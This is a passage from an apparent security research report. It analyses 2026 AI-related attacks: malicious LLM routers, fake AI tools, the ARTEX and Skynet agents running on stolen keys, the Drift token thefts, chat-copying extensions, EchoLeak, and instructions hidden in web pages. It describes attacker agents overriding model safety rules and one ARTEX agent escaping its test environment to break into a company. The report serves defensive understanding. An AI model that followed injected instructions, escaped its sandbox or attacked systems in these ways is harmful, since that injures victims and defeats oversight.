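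The study also tested too few paid routers for a useful comparison with free ones. One of the 28 paid routers inserted code (3.6 percent), compared with eight of the 400 free ones (2 percent). Even if the 28 had been a random sample, the true rate for paid routers could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 percent. Developers therefore can't tell from these figures whether paid routers are safer or more dangerous than free ones.

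More importantly, the study counted routers, and nobody knows how much traffic each one carries. The nine malicious routers could have harmed 90 people if they had ten customers each, or thousands if even one of them was popular. *The Cost of Proxies* cites a survey that found Taobao sellers with more than 30,000 repeat purchases, which shows that some relays are large but not whether any of those were malicious.

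Academic researchers use unofficial routers too, not only people looking for a bargain. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models, used in 187 academic papers. This count doesn't show what share of all model traffic goes through such services.

Fu and colleagues cite more than 240 million downloads of LiteLLM's Docker image as a sign of how common routers have become. That figure is almost irrelevant to this question, because a company that installs LiteLLM on its own server isn't sending its prompts to an unknown seller on Taobao. The 2.1 percent is best read as a warning about anonymous relays, and it can't be reliably converted into a percentage of developers or requests.

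#### A leaked key and 20 decoy routers

A router can also expose its customers when its operator means them no harm. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, which others used to generate 100 million tokens and run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *The Cost of Proxies* reports that the researchers had posted the key on Chinese forums and in chat groups, where relay operators could find it.

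The researchers also set up 20 weakly protected decoy routers. Visitors from 147 internet addresses sent requests through them, using two billion tokens. The traffic contained 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. A malicious router operator could have collected these credentials without altering any answers. Some visitors may have been relay operators passing on their customers' requests, and others may have been developers who found a free router and connected their own agents.

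In 401 of the 440 sessions (91 percent), the agent could run commands without asking the user. An attacker in the researchers' position could have sent those agents malicious commands without needing human approval. People who use unprotected routers may be less careful than other developers, so the rate among all Codex users may be lower. In laboratory tests by Fu and colleagues, none of four coding agents resisted altered answers without extra protection.

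Unlike a key thief, a relay operator already has access to models and sells it. A dishonest operator values the customer's AWS account, cryptocurrency and source code more than another model key, and the customer's AI agent is a convenient way to reach them.

### Fake tools and borrowed AI names

Criminals also trick developers into installing malware disguised as AI tools, sometimes with no connection to AI beyond the name. jacobsantos.pages.dev's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* describes a campaign that had used changing AI-themed bait since February 2026. When Anthropic exposed code from Claude Code through a packaging error, the criminals posted fake copies of the "leaked" program on GitHub in less than a day. Running one installed Vidar, an infostealer, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the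 victim's computer.

The criminals used Claude Code's name to get developers to run malware. They didn't break into Claude Code or exploit a flaw in it, so fixing it would not have protected the victims. Any other name that made developers curious enough to run the malware would also have worked.

Another campaign used the name of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted OpenClaw malware campaign hides in fake GitHub repos* reports that the security company Netskope found a fake OpenClaw installation tool on GitHub, along with bait for gamers, cryptocurrency users and people looking for pirated software. OpenClaw already had official installation instructions, so users didn't need the tool. The mixture of bait suggests that the criminals cared more about finding people who would run an unfamiliar program than about attacking AI agents.

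FakeGit is harder to classify. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Island found nearly 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, including more than 800 posing as MCP servers or AI skills, add-ons that extend what an agent can do. The criminals copied real projects, created profiles resembling those of real developers and wrote convincing descriptions. The download contained SmartLoader, a program that maintains the attackers' access to the computer and can install other malware, such as the infostealer StealC.

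Only about one in nine of the 7,600 repositories posed as skills or MCP servers. Around 1,400 involved AI tools or workflows in general, if the ambiguous count in thenote.app's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* refers to repositories rather than the accounts behind them. On that reading, more than four-fifths had nothing to do with AI. Island describes an established malware operation that had targeted developers for years and then expanded into AI add-ons. Quoting 7,600 as the number of attacks on AI products would therefore be badly misleading. One group can also create repositories in bulk, and the figure doesn't show how many people installed the malware.

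The fake MCP servers do exploit something specific to AI products, though, because developers expect an MCP server to connect an agent to their email or files and may not be surprised when it asks for broad access. Some of the fakes were also easier to find because public directories of AI add-ons listed them. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up malicious repositories without being given a link.

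A developer who asks an assistant for a tool may trust its suggestion more than an unfamiliar search result, and an agent with permission to install software might install the tool before the developer checks it. The malware itself is ordinary, but the AI product helps deliver it. Companies can reduce this risk by letting agents install add-ons only from a vetted list, but that would not have protected a gamer who downloaded a fake copy of OpenClaw.

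## ARTEX and Skynet, attackers' agents that steal AI keys

In 2026, some attackers used AI agents for the repetitive work of searching for exposed gateways and leaked keys. An agent uses a model at every step, which costs money. In November, Amazon reported that the agents in one campaign had used the keys they stole to pay for their searches. The security company Symantec had captured a tool with a similar design that summer. If stolen keys really do cover the full cost of the models, the operators of such a campaign can keep searching at no model cost to themselves for as long as they find new victims.

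### ARTEX and the people who run it

ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal. According to Columbus Post, a planning agent divides the goal into smaller tasks, and worker agents run security tools and use a language model to interpret the results. ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so the operator has to connect one.

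Criminals used agents before ARTEX existed. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code for weeks. But ARTEX was free and ready to use, and attackers were using it within weeks. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used ARTEX to break into a South Korean finance company. The developer denied involvement and withdrew the code, but by then other GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies.

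The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them live and reachable from the internet, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Censys counted 1,465. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* adds that about 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct.

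None of these figures measures the number of criminals. One security researcher was using ARTEX for a benchmark when the agent escaped its test environment and broke into a sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for developers. WorkOS now uses ARTEX to test its own systems. The figures could also miss careful attackers, who would keep the control panel behind a firewall, where neither company could see it.

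### How Amazon got the agents' records

An agent sends the model its instructions and a record of its work with every request, and whoever runs the model can read them. Amazon took advantage of this by making some of the decoys in MadPot, its worldwide decoy network, pose as services for accessing models. Moses, who wrote Amazon's post, reports that ARTEX agents sent these decoys requests containing their "operating memory" from criminal campaigns. Presumably the agents' operators had found the decoys while looking for free model access and let their agents use them.

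The largest campaign in the records was a search for keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* and Columbus Post describe its stages:

1. **Search.** The agents looked for AI applications that anyone on the internet could reach. They gave priority to gateways such as LiteLLM and One API, because one gateway may hold keys for several providers. They also searched public code and software packages for leaked keys.
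2. **Extraction.** They tried to get in through ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords, unfinished installations and known software flaws, and to copy the keys.
3. **Testing.** They checked whether each key worked and graded it by what it could reach.
4. **Pooling.** They added working keys to a shared pool, which paid for the models that ran the next searches.

Human operators still directed the campaign. They gave the agents a fixed order of countries to work through, told them to prefer companies' live sites over personal projects, and ruled out government domains and targets in mainland China.

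Amazon calls this the most prominent ARTEX campaign it saw, but its decoy servers were more likely to detect campaigns of this kind. Operators who pay for a model through their own accounts have no reason to send requests to a stranger's server, so their agents' records would never reach a decoy. Amazon can therefore tell from MadPot that some ARTEX users steal model keys, but not what share of them do.

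Microsoft has separate evidence of such thefts. Help Net Security reports that, since August, attackers have used ARTEX to search GitHub for leaked secrets, use the ones that worked to break into Microsoft cloud accounts, and steal keys for AI services, among other things. In one case, an agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes. The FBI's 13 November alert about ARTEX is weaker confirmation because, as Cybernews points out, it summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents.

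### What Amazon could not confirm

The agents' records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon warns that the attackers may not have broken into all of them. It could not verify every result the agents recorded.

Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left the databases open, so it could read what the agents had done. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the operators set 292 objectives and then left the agents to work alone. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing. Some agents had mistaken a successful server reply for a successful theft.

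Testing a model key is simpler than stealing cryptocurrency because the key either produces an answer or doesn't, so the key hunters' records may be more reliable. But the agents sent their working records to Amazon's decoys, so whatever test the operators used for model access had let the decoys through.

Amazon links the activity, with moderate confidence, to several separate groups connected to China. Its evidence includes prompts in simplified Chinese, computers set to Chinese time, the choice of targets, and tools that such groups often use. The language alone would be weak evidence, as with the Russian prompts in Sysdig's 2024 sample, but the instruction to avoid mainland China strengthens the case. Columbus Post probably errs in applying "moderate confidence" to the use of ARTEX instead, because Moses states that use as a fact, and both Cybernews and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX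 AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* apply the phrase to the link with China.

Press accounts also disagree about when the campaign ended. Cybernews writes that it began on 3 October and that Amazon's discovery disrupted it on 5 November. Columbus Post writes that the agents were still contacting the decoys in mid-November, but it may have based that date on when Amazon published its post, 13 November. Moses says the decoys captured the requests between 3 October and 5 November. The campaign may have started before the first capture and continued after the last one, so the "month" in the headlines is how long Amazon observed it.

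### Skynet

Symantec's case also began with an agent that sent its instructions to a decoy. The operators expected a working model at the other end and sent the entire prompt, including definitions of about 74 tools. In the prompt, they told the model to look for new targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. In a mode they called "Skynet", the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operators also tried to override the models' safety rules.

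According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), the tool looked for open model servers, company gateways and MCP servers. It could find many of them with a single scanner because most AI tools accept requests in OpenAI's format. The thief uses the model without paying, stays anonymous and doesn't have to worry that a provider will close the account.

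Others had seen parts of this before. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool. Zenity's decoys also recorded similar visitors.

TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes cryptomining as Skynet's main goal. A day after the prompt arrived, another address sent the decoy a request to decode a hidden script that would have installed the mining program XMRig. The script seemed intended for camera servers. In this design, the operators would save money by using stolen models and earn it by mining.

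Coverage of the case often mentions more than 127,000 requests. That figure covers all traffic to the decoy from its setup until Symantec published its report on 21 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, and most were searches for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for settings files. Symantec doesn't say how many attackers sent them, and Skynet's operators may have sent only a few of the requests.

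The number of Skynet's victims is also unknown. TechRadar writes that the criminals "were also able to steal sensitive data", but the decoy ran none of their tools, so it couldn't have recorded a theft. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, citing The Register, reports that the researchers have no evidence that anyone has used the tool in real large-scale attacks. Symantec captured a plan for an attack, which may not work against real servers.

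### Google's six-hour campaign and a server with 23,800 secrets

Google has better evidence of a successful theft. Mandiant investigated an attacker, probably after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud and set up a group of agents there. Biometric Update reports that the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign to collect credentials in less than six hours, using an AI coding chatbot and written instructions for the agents. The agents looked for vulnerable systems, collected credentials, fixed technical problems and changed IP addresses without human intervention. Because they worked from the victim's cloud, their requests came from legitimate addresses.

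The campaign stole thousands of other organisations' credentials. The case shows how fast an attacker can build such a system. Biometric Update doesn't say how many of the credentials were model keys or who paid for the chatbot, so it's unclear whether the system could have paid for itself.

Google also found an unprotected server belonging to another operation, with more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services. Again, it is unclear how many were for AI services and how many still worked. Okta's batch of infostealer data from thousands of computers contained only 24 working API keys, so the number of working keys here may also be low.

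Agents can also act quickly once they are inside a system. In a study published on 3 December, AWS concluded with moderate confidence that a visitor to a decoy MCP server was an autonomous agent. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the visitor picked out the tool that supplied fake cloud credentials in 348 milliseconds and tried the credentials within ten seconds. The visitor then carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes and asked for a key to Bedrock.

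The same study found that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technology rose by about 80 percent, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). ARTEX should not be credited with most of the rise in attacks on AI software, because it appeared only on 26 July, almost a month into the third quarter. AWS counted attempts, so the rise does not necessarily mean there were more attackers.

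### MONST3R-AI and the trouble with criminals' own figures

Someone who doesn't want to set up ARTEX can buy a similar tool called MONST3R-AI, which a seller advertises on a restricted criminal forum. It runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The buyer enters the keys, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. The seller provides no model, so the owners of the keys pay for the scans.

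The seller claims that the tool made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, an average of more than five per machine. Bitsight, which found the advert, can't verify this. The figure comes from the seller's own dashboard, and a "finding" could be anything from a password to a harmless setting. Nobody outside the operation knows what share of the findings are real, but Bitsight thinks the tool would be effective even if only a small share were, according to Help Net Security.

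Another criminal dashboard shows how unreliable such figures can be. In July 2026 the Chinese security team XLab examined the control panel of NadMesh, a network of infected machines that searched for exposed AI services and cloud keys. According to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026), the panel showed 17,700 installations in total but 95,700 in the previous 24 hours, and it gave two different numbers of active machines. The operator had no known customers to impress, so these errors may be bugs, but a seller also has a reason to exaggerate.

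| Case | Source of the evidence | What paid for the model | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ARTEX campaign | Agents' records, sent to Amazon's decoys | Pool of stolen keys | Hundreds of targets named, number breached unknown |
| Skynet | Instructions sent to Symantec's decoy | Exposed models and stolen keys, according to the design | Number of victims unknown |
| Google's six-hour campaign | Mandiant's investigation | Not reported | Thousands of stolen credentials |
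| MONST3R-AI | Advert on a criminal forum | Stolen keys supplied by the buyer | 1,072 findings claimed, none verified |

### Can stolen keys pay for the search?

Amazon says the main ARTEX campaign was "organized as a self-sustaining operation". Symantec makes a weaker claim about Skynet, saying its design would make each compromise "capable of funding the next". Both describe how the operators arranged the work, but judging whether it pays for itself requires figures on its costs and returns.

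The agents break even if each dollar's worth of inference they use leads to stolen keys that provide at least another dollar's worth:

**working keys found per dollar of inference × usable value of each key ≥ 1**

The usable value of a key is the inference the agents can get from it per hour, multiplied by the hours until someone revokes it. A spending limit or a low credit balance can reduce that value.

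Suppose the agents use $50 worth of inference to find each working key, and can get $10 worth an hour from each one. These numbers are assumptions and don't come from any of the cases.

- If a key lasts 2 hours, it provides $20, and the operators have to find the other $30 elsewhere.
- If it lasts 5 hours, it provides $50, and the search breaks even.
- If it lasts 24 hours, it provides $240, almost five times what it cost to find.

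If finding a key took $500 worth of inference instead, the key would have to last 50 hours. And if every key had a spending limit of $20, the search in the first example would lose money no matter how long the keys lasted.

How the agents use a key can also affect how long it lasts. Heavy use is more likely to alert the owner, so agents with a pool of keys can draw less attention by using each one lightly. But any thief can find a key in public code, and several may use it at once, competing for the same quota and getting the key revoked sooner.

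Averages can be misleading here because a few keys may be worth far more than the rest. A thief got roughly $600,000 worth of inference from METR's key, which would pay for finding another 12,000 keys at the assumed cost of $50 each. One such key could therefore fund a campaign even if most of the others ran out within minutes. But a campaign could also go for weeks without finding one, and its operators would have to pay for it until then. A campaign that lasts a month may have paid for itself, or its operators may have put in more money.

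The yield probably also falls over time. The agents will find the easiest targets first, and an owner who discovers the theft may close the gateway as well as replace the keys. The campaign can continue indefinitely only if other people keep making new mistakes.

#### Cheap models make self-funding easier and less important

Check Point found that operators ran large ARTEX attacks for a few hundred dollars, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Assuming the failed cryptocurrency campaign cost $400, each of its 400,791 messages cost about a tenth of a cent. Calls in the Jet Night theft averaged about $2.

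At such low prices, even a few modest keys could keep the agents running. But operators who need only a few hundred dollars' worth of inference could pay for it themselves or buy it from a reseller. At the 95 percent discount that one reseller offered on GLM, the $50 search in the example would cost about $2.40. So saving money on inference is a poor explanation for a campaign against hundreds of targets. The operators may care more about anonymity, or may plan to use the keys for expensive models or sell them. Neither Cybernews nor Columbus Post mentions any sales.

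Not every stolen key is useful to the agents, either. An OpenAI key doesn't give access to DeepSeek's models, and cheap DeepSeek models were the most common choice in the ten installations that Check Point examined. One of the operators had connected Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but ran into its safety restrictions and switched to more permissive Chinese models. An Anthropic key may therefore sell for a good price on the underground market but be poorly suited to running a hacking agent.

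#### The missing numbers

Testing Amazon's claim would require knowing how many working keys the agents found, how much inference they used to find them, how much inference they got from each key before it stopped working, and how much of their own money the operators spent. Cybernews, Columbus Post and The Vanguard USA give none of these numbers in their accounts of Amazon's findings, and neither does the coverage of Skynet and of Google's cases.

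Earlier experiments with leaked keys supply only some of the missing figures. Entro and hrbrmstr measured how soon thieves try a key, but not how much they get from it, because the planted keys couldn't run a model. METR's key lasted three weeks because of unusual circumstances. Model providers are best placed to supply the rest, since they can see when use of a key suddenly changes, what that use costs and when the key stops working. They would need to publish the typical loss per stolen key as well as the average, because one theft like METR's could raise the average enough to make thousands of nearly worthless keys look profitable.

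## Theft of conversations and customer data through AI chat products

The ARTEX agents searched for keys that would let them run models. AI chat products also hold credentials for their customers' other systems, and a thief can profit from those without running a model. In August 2025, intruders used credentials held by Drift, a chat assistant for company websites, to copy customer records from companies that used it. Later that year, security researchers found browser extensions that copied people's conversations with chatbots. Most of the extensions' millions of users had installed them from a company affiliated with a data broker, not from a known criminal group.

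### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Companies use Drift, which the sales software company Salesloft bought in 2024, to chat with visitors to their websites. According to The Record, they usually connect it to other systems to keep track of these contacts. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a string that lets one program use an account in another without the account's password.

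Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the thefts. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, covers the months before and after.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins, according to Mandiant |
| March to June | The intruders use Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated tasks |
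| By 8 August | They enter Drift's AWS account and take customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | They use the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

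In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account, and Mandiant's summary of the finished investigation doesn't explain it either. The summary reports that the intruders used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens, looked for secrets, and copied them along with code. One of those secrets may have given them access to Drift's AWS account.

The thieves could have carried out every step in the table without sending Drift a message, so a filter for malicious prompts would not have stopped them. A chat product with no language model would have lost the same data if it had held the same tokens. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft blames the GitHub break-in rather than a weakness in Drift. Salesloft has an interest in defending its product, but Mandiant's timeline supports its account on this point.

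The date the intruders stopped is less clear. Salesloft gave 18 August as the end of the Salesforce thefts and said soon afterwards that it saw no ongoing malicious activity. Mandiant's timeline of the whole intrusion runs until 5 September, 16 days after the companies revoked the Salesforce tokens. That may be the date Drift went offline, or the intruders may have kept some access to Drift until then.

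### Passwords in support requests

The thieves first counted the records in each Salesforce account, including customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then exported large amounts of data and searched it for secrets. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the main aim was to collect credentials, such as passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for the data storage service Snowflake.

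Support cases are a good place to look for credentials because a customer whose software won't connect may paste in the whole error message or settings file, including the password. Avalara, one of the affected companies, had advised its customers not to put credentials in support cases, but it still searched the cases for them after the breach. It had found none when it published its notice, *Updated information regarding a security update for Salesloft Drift*.

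The thieves deleted the search jobs they had run, but Google found that this did not affect the logs. Even with logs, a victim may not learn exactly what it lost. Salesforce told Avalara that its records could not recreate the search results the thieves saw. Avalara could determine only that the searches gave access to data such as business contacts, support cases and billing lines, and that the thieves could not reach attached files such as contracts.

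Google and Salesloft describe the theft of tokens and of data in connected systems, but not of visitors' chats with Drift. The chats may have been within reach, since Salesloft told customers to treat all data related to their Drift connections as potentially compromised. If the thieves ignored the chats, that would be consistent with a search for credentials such as AWS keys. These keys have a recognisable format, so a program can find them in millions of support cases, while most chats with a sales assistant contain little that a thief could use.

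### How many companies lost data

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and Salesforce Ben gives a figure of 760 affected companies. In early September, a later article from The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact, about 3 percent of Google's figure. TechRadar's *Grubhub says hackers stole company data in recent breach* counted at least 31 victims of related breaches by January 2026.

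The higher counts probably include companies whose tokens the thieves held but whose data they never took, and the lower counts leave out companies that did not publicly report being affected. The figure of more than 700 is therefore best read as the number of companies exposed, and 22 as the minimum number affected at the time.

Salesloft first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google withdrew that reassurance after finding the email thefts, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. The software company Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, and its Salesforce account was untouched, but its own check found that Drift's email connection had exposed one of its mailboxes.

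### Extortion in 2026

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, which shut the thieves out of the customers' Salesforce accounts, but the thieves still had whatever passwords and keys they had copied. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni said that such secrets stay valid until each customer replaces them. He expected more extortion as attackers made money from what was left.

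The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach in January 2026, five months after the Drift thefts. According to SC Media, the attackers demanded payment in Bitcoin and threatened to publish two sets of data. The newer set came from Zendesk, which Grubhub uses for its customer support chat, and the attackers are believed to have got in with credentials from the Drift thefts. The other set was Salesforce data from February 2025, six months before the Drift thefts, so it can't have come from them. Grubhub said that financial data and order histories were not affected.

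In March, hackers made a much larger demand, asking TELUS Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company, for $65 million. AlgeriaTech's *The Anatomy of a SaaS Supply Chain Cascade* reports that the hackers found the company's Google Cloud credentials in the stolen Drift data. They claimed to have taken nearly a petabyte (a million gigabytes), including call records and voice recordings, though they had a reason to exaggerate the amount. TELUS Digital confirmed a breach but reportedly refused to negotiate.

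Both reports name the extortion group ShinyHunters as the party demanding money. Google tracks the Drift thieves under a different label, UNC6395. IT Brew writes that they are reportedly not part of ShinyHunters, though Michal thinks there may be some overlap. If the groups are separate, someone must have passed on or sold the credentials, which would make the Drift thieves suppliers to an extortion business, much as some intruders supply LLM Mixers. The available evidence doesn't establish whether the groups are separate.

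Drift never fully recovered. In February 2026 Salesforce told IT Brew that it had restored its connections to Salesloft's products, except for any Drift app. Salesloft, now called Clari + Salesloft after a merger, has since announced that it will gradually close Drift and refer customers to the AI sales company 1mind. It presents this as a move to better technology.

### Browser extensions that copy conversations

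Criminals can steal conversations without breaking into the company that runs the chatbot, because a browser extension with permission to read web pages can copy both sides of a chat on the user's own computer. Researchers at the security company Secure Annex call this "prompt poaching", according to Hackread's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Found Collecting ChatGPT and DeepSeek Data from 900,000 Users*.

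In December 2025 Koi Security, which sells protection against harmful extensions, reported the largest case. It found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension that hides where a user's internet traffic comes from, copied every prompt and reply on ten AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the time and details of the session. The extension's publisher had added the copying in an update on 9 July 2025, and browsers install such updates automatically. The copying continued when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

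Koi found the same code in three other products from the publisher, one of them an ad blocker. Together the four had about 6.65 million users on Chrome and 1.38 million on Microsoft Edge, for a total of just over 8 million. Some of these users may never have used a chatbot, and anyone who had installed one of the products in both browsers, or had installed two of them, would be counted twice.

The publisher is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker (a company that collects and sells information about people). Its privacy policy says it collects AI prompts and replies and discloses prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". The consent screen also mentions AI chats, but presents the collection as a way to protect the user. People who installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the updated screen. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy*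 (2025) calls the case a grey area, because the company technically disclosed something that most users would never knowingly accept.

Koi has strong evidence of the copying, since it examined the code and saw where the data went. Its claim that the company sells the conversations rests on the privacy policy, which is less specific. According to the policy, BiScience turns raw browsing data into "insights" that it shares with business partners. Those partners might receive only statistics, such as how many people asked a chatbot about a certain brand of car, or they might receive whole conversations, including those in which people discuss their illnesses.

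The other case looks more like crime. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar from the company AITOPIA. One had more than 600,000 users and the other more than 300,000. They asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", then copied users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all their open tabs. They sent this data every 30 minutes to a server whose operators OX could not identify.

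Web addresses can be as sensitive as the chats. OX says they may contain search terms, the names of a company's internal systems or session tokens. Removing one extension opened the store page for the other, so some people may have installed both. The number of victims could then be lower than the 900,000 downloads.

OX reported the extensions to Google on 29 December 2025. They are no longer in the Chrome store, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*. Before that, the more popular one carried Google's "Featured" badge, as did Urban VPN Proxy. The badge is supposed to mean that Google has reviewed the extension, but it did little to help users avoid this kind of collection.

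### What stolen conversations are worth to a criminal

OX lists corporate espionage, identity theft, targeted phishing and sale on underground forums as possible uses of the chats, but doesn't report that any of these happened. Koi doesn't describe a criminal buyer either. The best evidence that anyone pays for conversations comes from BiScience's marketing business and the Chinese relays that reportedly sell their customers' prompts. The operators of the fake AITOPIA extensions may also have had a commercial buyer in mind, since a data broker would want chats combined with browsing history.

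Documented cases of extortion with stolen chatbot conversations are harder to find. The closest is the Grubhub case, in which attackers threatened to publish data from a system used for support chats. But those chats were between customers and a delivery company, possibly with human staff, and the attackers wanted money from Grubhub, not from the people in the chats.

Some cases may never have become public. Someone blackmailed over a private conversation has good reason to keep quiet, and may not know that a browser extension leaked it. A company that loses a contract because a competitor read its employees' prompts may never find out why.

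Still, stolen conversations are hard to make money from. A blackmailer has to find a damaging chat among thousands of requests for recipes and spreadsheet help, work out who wrote it, contact that person and persuade them to pay. Someone who finds a working password can use it right away. Criminals could use a language model to search the chats, which would make large collections more valuable. But they would probably look for pasted passwords and keys first, as the Drift thieves did with support cases.

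### EchoLeak

In June 2025, two months before the Drift thefts, the start-up Aim Security published EchoLeak, a flaw that could have made an AI assistant itself leak data. The assistant was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read an employee's email, files and Teams chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that an attacker only had to send the employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and make the employee's browser send company data to the attacker. This could include anything Copilot was working with, including the whole conversation so far.

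Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open a link or an attachment, though they did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot read the message while scanning email in the background, but the academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) assumes that the victim asks Copilot for something after the email arrives. Ravia's account supports the case study. He describes ways to make Copilot more likely to retrieve the email, which would be unnecessary if Copilot acted on every incoming message.

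Nobody has reported any criminal use of EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Aim knew of no victims. Neither Goldman nor Ravia explains how Microsoft checked. The attack could stop Copilot from naming the email as a source, so a victim would have had little reason to complain, and Microsoft's own records would be the main evidence. Microsoft's "critical" rating, reported in SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reflects how much damage the flaw could have done. The case study's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a real product.

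Criminals may have left attacks like EchoLeak alone because they offered too little data, rather than because they took too much work. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot before they found the flaw, but the Drift intruders were patient too, since 139 days passed between the start of the intrusion and the first Salesforce thefts. That one break-in gave them tokens for hundreds of companies, and with each token they could search a company's records directly. EchoLeak would have given an attacker only pieces of what one employee could see, and only when that employee asked Copilot a suitable question.

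That might have been enough for a spy interested in a single company, especially since the attack required no break-in. But a flaw can be new enough for researchers to publish without being useful to thieves, who need a method that works repeatedly on strangers and produces something to sell.

The lack of known victims is also weak evidence about what criminals would do with a similar flaw, because Aim kept EchoLeak secret until Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft took five months, trying a fix in April and finding further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that AI agents share the underlying weakness of processing trusted instructions and untrusted text together, so other products may have similar flaws.

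Once Microsoft had a working fix, it could protect every customer at once, with no action needed from them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens within two days of the last reported theft, but only the customers could replace the passwords and keys that the thieves had already copied.

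## Instructions hidden in web pages to manipulate AI agents

EchoLeak required an email to an employee of the target company. Anyone who can edit a web page can try a similar attack by hiding instructions in it for every AI agent that reads the page. Several teams searched the web for such instructions in 2026 and found thousands. Most appeared to come from people who were joking, promoting a business or trying to keep AI companies away from their writing. A few tried to make agents send money, but none of the studies documents an agent doing so outside a test.

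### How a web page can give a model instructions

When someone asks an agent to summarise a web page, the agent's software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page into one text for the model.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that many applications built on language models have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from other people's data. A database program can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so a name that looks like a command does no harm. A language model receives everything as text. The developer can put labels around a web page to mark it as untrusted, but the labels are also text, so an attacker can imitate them.

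Developers also train newer models to give their own instructions priority over text from elsewhere. According to *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, this only partly reduces known threats. Gavish doesn't expect a one-time fix, because models, their tools and the material they read keep changing.

A model can't ignore every instruction on a page, because users often want it to follow some. If a developer asks an agent to install a program, the agent has to follow an installation guide written by a stranger. An attacker who wants money can add a step, such as buying a licence, and only has to make it look like part of the guide.

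An attacker can hide instructions in a web page by placing them outside the visible area, writing them in white text on a white background, or putting them in a comment in the page's code. People who visit the page may see nothing unusual, but an agent's software may pass the hidden text to the model along with the rest of the page.

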